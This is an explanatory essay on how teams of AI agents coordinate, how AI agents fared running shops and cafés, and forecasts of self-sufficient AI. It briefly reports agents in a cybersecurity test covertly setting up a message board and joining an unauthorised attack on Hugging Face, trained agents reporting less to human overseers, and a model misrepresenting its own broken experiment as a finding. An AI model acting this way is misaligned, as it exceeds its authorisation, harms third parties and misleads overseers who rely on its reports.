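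People have the same difficulty, though perhaps to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents scored 23.3% in groups and 73.3% when they had all the facts. Dividing the information lowered accuracy by about 22 percentage points for people and 50 for the agents, but three tasks are too few to estimate the size of the difference precisely.

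The groups failed mainly because individual agents didn't mention facts that only they had. They repeated the shared facts and agreed too early. With longer discussion, GPT-4.1's score fell from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. Asking the agents to share everything raised its score to only 46.7%. But when Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message, the groups did nearly as well as a single agent with all the facts, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

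Larger groups tended to do worse. GPT-4.1 agents scored 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four, 18.0% in groups of five, 28.3% in groups of six and 2.3% in groups of seven. The decline is uneven, and the scores for groups of five, six and seven each come from only five tasks, which differed between group sizes. Still, a larger group has more separate facts to share, and it may miss the answer if even one member stays silent.

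### Better rules for discussion

Li and colleagues also tried a simple protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting. The protocol does not tell the agents that their information differs. The researchers tested it on 18 tasks, along with two other changes:

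| How the group shared information | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| The two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent stated all its facts at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The improvement may look larger than it would on other tasks, because ordinary discussion went unusually badly on these 18. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark without any help. Even so, a few lines of instructions raised the score to 80%, which suggests that much of the original failure came from how the agents talked rather than from a fixed limit on what they could do together.

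A rule that helps one model can harm another. Telling one agent in a group of four to disagree with the others raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. The agents in HiddenBench also lacked the kind of written description of one another that helped people in the radio-building experiments.

A newer method adjusts the discussion as it goes. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, use a controller that isn't given the answer but tracks how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether they are repeating themselves. If the agents are confident but have offered little new evidence, the controller can prompt the agent whose view differs most from the group's to challenge the leading option. If the discussion has become repetitive, it can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

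Babu and colleagues tested this method on hidden-profile tasks with 12 models. It produced better decisions than fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes better ones than when every agent had all the evidence. The method has a statistical guarantee that each step in the discussion will usually score close to the best available step on the controller's own formula, but not that the final decision will be correct. The controller has to try out the alternative steps before choosing one, which takes extra computing.

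Stating every fact at the start works when each agent has only a few, but it would not work for the 50 copies in the imaginary factory, each of which has read 2,000 different pages. The group would have to work out which facts mattered before sharing them, as the two-stage protocol and Consilience require. Neither method's results show how well it would work with thousands of pages per agent.

### More agents or more thinking

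Besides discussing a job, agents in a team have to divide it, hand over unfinished work and check the results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total amount of computing, so a team could not do better just by using more computing.

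The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which is easy to split into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Passing work between agents left less of the fixed budget for planning. A job like designing a gearbox may involve both kinds of work, since engineers can look up materials in parallel but can't choose the bearings until they know the loads.

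Checking also mattered. By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The coordinator evidently still missed many errors, but the difference fits the calculation from Kremer's model, in which catching and redoing failed steps greatly raised the chance of finishing a product.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to lower the score on tasks that one agent already got right more than 45% of the time. The 45% is a rough threshold, and their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87% of the cases they held back to test it.

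Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued how teams of AI agents fail. They identified 14 kinds of failure, according to Kim and colleagues, and the teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, according to Imas and colleagues. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, losing context when they handed work over and failing to check it properly. The failure rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a single agent would have failed at the same tasks.

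Adding agents is one way to spend more computing on a problem. Another is to let one agent think for longer. Toby Ord compared the two in a September 2026 post called *Swarm scaling*, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises. Ord measured computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In his analysis, n agents that each use t tokens perform about as well as one agent that uses this many:

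n^λ × t

Imas and colleagues report Ord's estimates of λ as 0.48 to 0.68. Ten agents therefore perform as well as one agent thinking three to five times as long. If the same range held for a thousand agents, they would match one agent thinking about 28 to 110 times as long. In one of Ord's comparisons, four agents needed twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each used half as many as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in half the time.

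So a team can be useful even when it is wasteful. The owner of a stopped production line might pay twice as much to find the fault in half the time. Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's λ doesn't measure this gain in speed and therefore probably understates the economic value of AI teams.

### What changed in 2026

Most of the teams in these tests were models trained to work alone and then told to cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would change. By November 2026, Zarov, Course and colleagues had trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists with different roles. They share files and a message board, and must finish before a deadline. Training rewards all of them for the group's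 result and does not try to measure each copy's contribution.

On a test of advanced mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% as a single agent and 39.0% as a company of up to nine agents. The average gain over 16 tests was only 3.6 percentage points, and the company did not help with coding. A single agent that used as many tokens as the company got about four fifths of the average gain but took about three times as long. This fits Ord's conclusion that the main benefit of a team is speed.

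Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same company structure without training them for it, and each scored lower on 12 of the 16 tests than it had working alone. One of them had the same base model as Avalon-M1, so the difference between those two probably came from Avalon-M1's later training.

Training also changed how the agents organised themselves. On software projects, lead roles rose from about 1% of hires to 11%, and the leads became the main source of information for their teams. Garicano's theory would predict something similar, since a hierarchy saves everyone from consulting everyone else. Agents reviewed other agents' work in 67% of runs, up from 40%. But they reported less to human overseers in two of three safety tests, though they still refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because nothing in the training rewarded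 it.

Other researchers have reduced how much agents have to read. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, a group of eight has 56 pairs of sender and reader, and a group of 128 has 16,256. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that the number of tokens rose with the square of the group's size, and that performance rose and then fell as the group grew. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents didn't have to read everyone's output. On a test of web research, a group of eight scored 60.0%, while a group of 16 using an older method scored 26.0% with a similar amount of computing. The new system also did better with a single agent, so part of the gap didn't come from teamwork.

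Copies of one model can also usefully follow different paths. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies through a hub where each could pick up the others' partial results. As the group grew, each copy needed fewer searches, and the copies still took different routes to the answer. But the gain in each copy's own accuracy levelled off at about five copies. Similarly, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building apps used the fewest tokens each when there were about eight of them.

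Much larger groups can still get more done if cost doesn't matter. *Agensh* (2026) had groups of GPT-5.6-sol agents rebuild existing software in six hours, and measured what share of the software's tests the new version passed. Over five projects, the average was 19.3% for one agent, 20.7% for eight, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. On the document converter pandoc, one agent passed 33.9% of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9% and 1,024 agents passed 55.1%, so the last eightfold increase in agents added about four percentage points. All the groups had the same amount of time, so the larger ones could use far more computing than the single agent.

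The largest group worked on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof. If agents were as poor at pooling results as the early HiddenBench scores suggest, a group of that size could have worked only if most of its members hardly needed one another. That may be partly true. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what a single agent can do by working for a long time. OpenAI's researchers have also found that agents trained in groups easily fall into working independently.

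An incident in July 2026 suggests that recent agents can share information without being told to. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. Imas and colleagues report that the agents found a shared storage area and used it to set up a message board, where they exchanged about 70,000 messages. About 700 of them then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had pooled their knowledge, but also false beliefs about how the test was graded.

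### From puzzles to furnaces

HiddenBench contains only tasks that one agent can solve from the facts supplied. That makes it a good test of communication, but it excludes a common problem in making physical goods, which is that nobody knows the necessary fact yet. When Sauder and Williams began smelting iron, they had to run the furnace to learn that they needed much more air, because neither of them knew it beforehand.

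Physical trials also limit how much a larger group can speed up experimentation. Suppose each attempt at smelting takes 15 hours of planning and 15 hours in the furnace. Agents that could plan instantly would halve the time per attempt, but 10,000 of them sharing one furnace would still need 15 hours for each attempt. A larger group might choose better experiments and so need fewer attempts, but it would need more furnaces, ore and charcoal to run several at once.

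Mathematics and software are unusually easy to check because a computer can verify a formal proof and rerun a program's tests after every change. Factory tests can miss faults, as they did with the mobile devices that Moon and colleagues followed. An AI collective that learned only from the factory's own tests would miss the same faults. Partial success is also worth less in manufacturing than in software, where passing 55% of a program's tests is progress, because a toaster with only 55% of its parts working has to be scrapped.

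Sharing information could be easier in a factory than in a hidden-profile task, because sensors can post temperatures, pressures and stock levels automatically. The group would not have to rely on each agent to mention them. This helps only with things that someone has thought to measure.

The experiments were also short. The groups in *Agensh* worked for six hours, and some of Avalon-M1's training runs lasted a little over five hours. Agents running a factory would have to keep their shared notes accurate for years as the products, suppliers and AI models changed.

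## AI agents at work in businesses and factories

### Learning from the best support workers

A business has years of records of how its people did their jobs, and an AI system can learn from them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a large software company that gave its customer-support workers an AI assistant. The assistant read each customer chat, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Workers could edit or ignore the suggestions. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and helped small American businesses with problems that took about 40 minutes each to resolve.

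The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and only two people to run the training. Members of the same team therefore got it at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet. Their data cover 5,172 workers and 3 million chats. Managers decided who went first, and the workers they chose were already faster than those who never got the assistant. Comparing each worker's results with their own earlier results removes most of this bias. A small pilot in which the company chose users at random gave similar results, although the researchers had no data on its control group.

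With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, or about 2.3 instead of 2. They finished each chat sooner and handled more chats at once. The share of problems they solved and customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained 30%. Workers with two months in the job and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months in the job and no assistant. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell a little.

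Novices gained most because the assistant had learned largely from their best colleagues. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. These workers tend, for example, to ask more questions before they offer a solution, which saves them from solving the wrong problem. The assistant picked up such habits from transcripts without anyone having to turn them into rules, much as Polanyi's apprentice learns from a master.

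Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the messages of less skilled workers became more like those of skilled ones, but this is weak evidence of learning because the workers were often sending text that the assistant had suggested. Software failures provide better evidence. When the assistant stopped working, people who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. Those people may have been keener to learn in the first place, but some know-how still seems to have passed from the best workers to the novices through the model.

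The assistant used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, so the 15% is a poor guide to what current models could do. But newer models don't necessarily bring larger gains everywhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved the conversations but did not resolve more of the underlying problems. The AI also disrupted the work of the best performers.

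A better model would only partly remove the limits of learning from records. The assistant offered no suggestions on topics with too few past chats. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which workers had seldom met but which still appeared often enough in the records. When a new version of the software has a new bug, somebody has to work out the answer before any record of it exists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if experts stop producing their own solutions, later versions of the assistant will have fewer to learn from. The top workers in their study followed the assistant more and more, even though its suggestions made their chats slightly worse. In Ide's model, a similar loss occurs because juniors no longer learn from experts.

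### A shop in an office

The support assistant gave advice and left the decisions to people. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let an agent make the decisions for a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop at first consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

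The first version used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, and quickly found two when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that employees could take free from a fridge next to the shop, and continued to do so after a customer pointed this out.

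An Anthropic employee asked the AI agent running a shop why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. According to Anthropic, the agent called this an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days. It evidently understood the argument, though it didn't act on it for long. The shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once, so the agent could save notes for later, but Anthropic still counts learning and memory among its main weaknesses.

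The second version used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. The shop now rarely had a losing week. The agent could see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering anything. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Anthropic considers these required checks one of the most effective changes and compares them to the institutional memory of a human firm. They also resemble the corrections that managers built into the line at the car plant. In both cases people worked out most of the corrections, so the agent itself had learned only part of the know-how the shop gained.

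Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the same period, and its employees were getting tired of haggling, so no one can tell how much of the improvement came from better models.

Anthropic also gave Claudius two AI colleagues. One designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other custom goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. The other, a chief executive called Seymour Cash, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which made it less suited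 to checking Claudius's work.

Anthropic had set up a channel for its agents to report to one another, but agents can also pool findings unprompted. About 1,200 agents did so on an unsanctioned message board, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for the evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

Even the improved shop needed people to step in. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large amount of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The law is well known and was probably in the models' training data, but they failed to connect it with the request. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shop in their newsroom. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt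 after the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock.

### A café, a store and fifteen start-ups

Andon Labs later let agents run a café and a store open to the public. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. The lead agent hires people to do the physical work.

An agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Many businesses do much of this work in similar ways, often through forms and websites. The agent did worse at running the café day to day. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered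 too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Once an old order was outside the window, the agent could no longer take it into account.

By 12 May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Andon Labs hoped that most of the spending was for setup, which was reasonable after a month but harder to believe by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by then the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. Sales had probably fallen, since the café took in about $200 a day in its first month, and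 ten customers would have to spend $20 each to match that. Some early customers may have come mainly to see a café run by an AI.

The owners of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, Slashdot's headline about a reporter's visit described a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and that someone had to remind it of the policy before the dismissal.

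When the agent forgot about the gloves and the policy, it failed to renew know-how it had once had. Better records might fix this fairly easily, since even a simple stock list would show 3,000 gloves. But a longer memory would not solve the separate problem of finding something that people in a particular street want to buy.

Newer models did no better in a much shorter trial. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, beginning on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could create sub-agents, but they had to deliver within 24 hours and could not contact strangers to find customers. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it made no sales and lost an average of $89,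 mostly on advertising.

This result is weak evidence about whether the models could run a business. Most human founders would also lose money in their first 77 hours, particularly if they could not approach customers. Ranking the models by profit over such a short period also favors the one that does least. A year-long test, with people running similar businesses under the same rules, would be far more informative.

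### Which results become public

The AI-run businesses are not a representative sample, because Andon Labs chose them and benefits from the attention they get. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Andon Market has no clear purpose except to market the start-up behind it, and admits that reporting on it helps with that marketing. An agent's mistakes, such as ordering thousands of gloves, also make better stories than correct orders.

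Early reports are especially unreliable. Landymore's article ran under a headline about the agent driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both articles were about the same café in its first month.

Companies that sell AI have a reason to publish their successes. Anthropic's account of its shop is more believable than most because so much of it is embarrassing. But the shop probably did worse than it would have with ordinary customers, because its customers were employees who enjoyed trying to break it. Companies that use AI successfully have a reason to keep the details from competitors. The net effect is unclear, but these conditions leave a lot of vivid evidence about small shops and much less about what AI does inside large firms.

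The customer-support study is stronger because it followed thousands of workers, including those who gained nothing. But it needed the company that made the assistant to cooperate, and a company with a disappointing product would have had less reason to let economists study it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also say that customer support suits this kind of AI well, since the conversations are already digital and many problems recur.

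### Tests on real jobs

Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoided some of these problems by testing AI on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no help.

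The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failed task, because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the other models' output that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Much of the rest of the work may have been sound, but the conclusion would have misled a reader who trusted it.

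In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the assessment in November with newer models. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its index of general capabilities. This is the best recent evidence that a model can score high on benchmarks and still be unable to do a job inside a firm, though it comes from one small organisation that does unusual work.

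The test is also a better measure of how a worker would do on the first day than over the first year. A human employee who made a cluttered chart would get feedback and do better next time, but the models got no second attempt. Epoch also removed one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and it now partly automates that task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work.

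Change has been faster in freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real projects in areas such as architecture, video and computer-aided design. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the paid professional's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, passed on 15.8%. Some of the increase came from better software around the models.

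A freelancer is an outsider, so the client usually has to put the necessary information in the brief. Knowledge of one firm's habits should therefore matter less in freelance projects than at Epoch. Fable 5 still failed on more than four fifths of the projects, which suggests that missing local knowledge was not its only problem.

### From chats to machines

None of these trials put an agent in charge of a production line. The nearest thing to manufacturing in Anthropic's shop was engraving logos on tungsten cubes. The shop lacked a machine for this, and the cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after people at Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and did the work themselves.

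Maintenance is the factory job that most resembles customer support, because a technician also hears about a symptom, looks for the cause and tries a remedy. An assistant trained on old repair records could suggest what to check first and leave the technician to decide. It would probably help new technicians more than experienced ones, for the same reason as in customer support.

But repair records are likely to be less detailed than support chats. A chat contains nearly everything that passed between the worker and the customer, including the questions that led to the answer. A technician might log only that they replaced a bearing, and leave out the noise that made them suspect it. There would also be far fewer records. A factory with 100 machines that each broke down once a month would record 1,200 repairs a year, so matching the 3 million chats in the support study would take 2,500 years.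 A current model would need fewer examples than GPT-3 did because it already has a lot of general information about bearings, but it would still have to learn how those 100 machines behave.

A manufacturer with the same machine in many plants could pool their records, much as the software company pooled its workers' chats. That would help more with faults in the machine's design than with faults caused by one plant's dust, power supply or operating practices. A wrong suggestion would also do more harm than it does in a chat, where the worker can apologise and try another answer. Stopping a production line to replace a good bearing loses output, and leaving a bad one in place could wreck the machine.

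## Forecasts of AI that can run its own supply chain

Forecasts of when AI could run factories, and the mines, power stations and toolmakers that supply them, rely mostly on the forecasters' own judgment. The figures indicate how confident an informed person is. Readers can check the forecasters' reasons more easily than their dates.

### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) sets a demanding target for such forecasts. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, along with the machines they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

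An AI population that ran its own supply chain would have to repair and eventually replace its power plants, buildings and chips just to keep running. To grow, it would also have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and build facilities to house them. Cotra suggests that it could grow for a while by switching to smaller models that need less hardware, but those savings would run out.

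An AI that knew how to run a power station would not count as self-sufficient if people still ran all the power stations and the AI had no robots there. Cotra accepts this requirement because she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

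Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. He and Cotra debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Neither Lee nor Cotra calculated these numbers from a model. Lee relies on what he has seen reporting on robotics. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. They still aren't, though he can't say exactly why. That is fair evidence that physical products spread slowly, but it may apply less to making chips, which earns much more than delivering lunch. Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and software at the same time, as AI becomes much more intelligent,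 so her forecast depends on progress nobody has seen yet.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee argues about know-how through a thought experiment. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular problem on one machine, and he expects that much of the economy depends on people like them.

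The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They wrote that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would have been uninvented in an important though qualified sense, and developing them again would partly be reinvention. Reinventing something should still be easier than inventing it, because people know that it can work.

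Machine settings could survive in a plant's records, as much of the know-how did at the car plant with the second shift, so they are not Lee's best example. The harder problem would be supplying the machines with parts that only the vanished toolmakers knew how to make.

China's attempt to build its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers with light, gives some idea of how long replacing the toolmakers might take. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export restrictions keep them out of China. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers working under false names built a prototype, partly from components of older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips, according to StratNews Global, and precise optics were a major difficulty.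 The government wanted working chips from it by 2028.

A source quoted in heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* said the prototype would have been impossible without the engineers' knowledge. This supports Lee, but less strongly than it first appears, because some of that knowledge may have been written down in ASML's documents, which would make it secret rather than tacit.

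Progress since then has been uneven. A Chinese start-up promises to commercialise its own EUV light source within three to five years. However, experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. China has done better with the previous generation of machines. The Straits Times (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that work has begun on the first of these for major Chinese chipmakers. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts planned output at only five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, although Chinese firms have caught up faster in equipment for etching wafers and coating them with thin layers.

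China has chip workers with experience but can't buy the best machines. Lee's survivors would have the machines but nobody who had used them, so the Chinese case is evidence only about rebuilding the toolmakers' know-how. Rebuilding it seems to take well over a decade for the newest machines, even with some of the right people, and less time for older ones. Lee's survivors would probably restart the older plants first. An AI could do the same, because it could run on older chips if it had more of them and more electricity.

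An AI population would have less time than people to restart chip production, because people can live without chips. If half of its chips failed every five years and restarting production took 20 years, only one chip in sixteen would still work at the end, and the AI would have lost most of the computing power it needed for the task.

### Training AI because it pays

Cotra first replies that the AI would already have much of the Taiwanese workers' know-how. Companies would have trained it on the workers' tasks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior succeeds as a model attempts a task. They would do this to make money, because TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes chips for many AI companies, can't expand fast enough to meet the demand Cotra expects, and plants outside Taiwan are short of trained workers.

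Lee agrees that more chip plants would be profitable but doubts that automation would lead to more being built. He expects that most routine work in the plants is already automated and that people are there mainly to fix machines. He admits he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view. Even if he is right, a company that can't find enough people to fix its machines has a good reason to train an AI to do it.

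It is harder to say whether the training would work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the group Forethought, points out that data on physical tasks is expensive to gather and suggests that workers could wear phones that record video and audio of their work. These recordings would capture far more than a repair log. But a wafer can spend months in a plant, so it might take that long to find out how a model's change to one setting affected the finished chips. Measurements during production would shorten the wait only for faults that show up early.

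The interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that the profit motive for automation also weakens further up the supply chain. If 10,000 technicians earn $60,000 a year each, their wages total $600 million a year, and saving that much could justify a large training programme. If three people at a small firm make a specialist valve at the same salary, their wages total $180,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of training an AI to replace them.

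Cotra answers that robots will become general. Training on a very broad range of text produced AI systems that could code, converse and write essays at about the same time, so companies did not build a separate system for each. She expects physical skills to develop the same way. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. With robots like that, even rare jobs would be worth automating. A general-purpose robot would still have to find out why some batches of valves leak. Binder's calculation also leaves out repairs, which Lee thinks will be a large cost.

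Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. While people are available and cheap to hire, nobody earns much by automating the last 1%, but an AI needs it to be self-sufficient. An AI that had mastered 99% of 10,000 essential jobs would still be unable to do 100 of them. Cotra's first reply is therefore persuasive for chip plants, where the money is, but less so for the thousands of small suppliers they depend on.

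### Learning by reading and trial

Cotra's second reply is meant to cover whatever the training missed. Given an unfamiliar task, a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. People also learned to make chips by reading and experimenting, so this could clearly work eventually. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long it would take.

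Present-day agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, as Cotra acknowledges. Andon Market's agent, for example, forgot its own attendance policy. Cotra expects both training and general learning ability to improve greatly within ten years. That seems likely for memory, which depends partly on keeping better records.

An AI that learned better would still have to wait for results. Lee argues in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that clever people think of better experiments but are still regularly surprised by the results, so the bottleneck is often the time and resources needed to gain experience. Sauder and Williams's slow progress with their furnaces fits this argument, though the help they later gave beginners shows how much time a good adviser can save.

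Lee's human survivors would have to train each technician, whereas an AI's copies could share whatever one of them learned. This would be a large advantage, but any learner would get very few attempts at learning to handle a fault that appears once in ten years or wrecks the machine.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines could take over an industry gradually, though participants in the debate treat self-sufficiency as a single event. In another post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds, using farming as an example. If every farm worker stopped working today, tractors and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000.

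Adequacy is the first point at which machines could produce something without people, however little. At parity, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, because they would only get in the way. Suppose people and AI together harvest 100 tonnes of wheat. These invented figures show what each threshold might look like:

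| Stage | Harvest without people | Harvest without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | about 100 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 5 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
| Parity | 60 tonnes | 55 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 105 tonnes | 40 tonnes |

The share of work that machines do is a poor guide to whether they have reached these thresholds. If machines did 99% of the work on a farm but only a person could clear a blocked harvester, the harvest without people would stop at the first blockage. Know-how matters most for adequacy, which requires machines to have some way of doing every essential job, even a slow and wasteful one. After that, much of the progress could come from doing the same jobs better.

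Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from chip plants to power stations. She expects adequacy in research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AI could learn skills from far less data than today's models need, so production would mostly require installing it and building enough robots. Lee's argument puts this step most in doubt, because an AI researcher can test many ideas on a computer, but an AI in a chip plant has to wait for wafers to be made, however well it learns.

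Cotra also notes that adequacy would be hard to spot, since nobody would hand over an industry to AI that could barely run it. As a smaller test, a chip company could keep its staff out of one production line for a month and count how often it had to send them back in.

### AI that directs unskilled people

Self-sufficient AI would need both know-how and bodies. A weaker milestone would be AI that has the know-how but relies on people for physical work. Cotra asks Lee to imagine people with no special training who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

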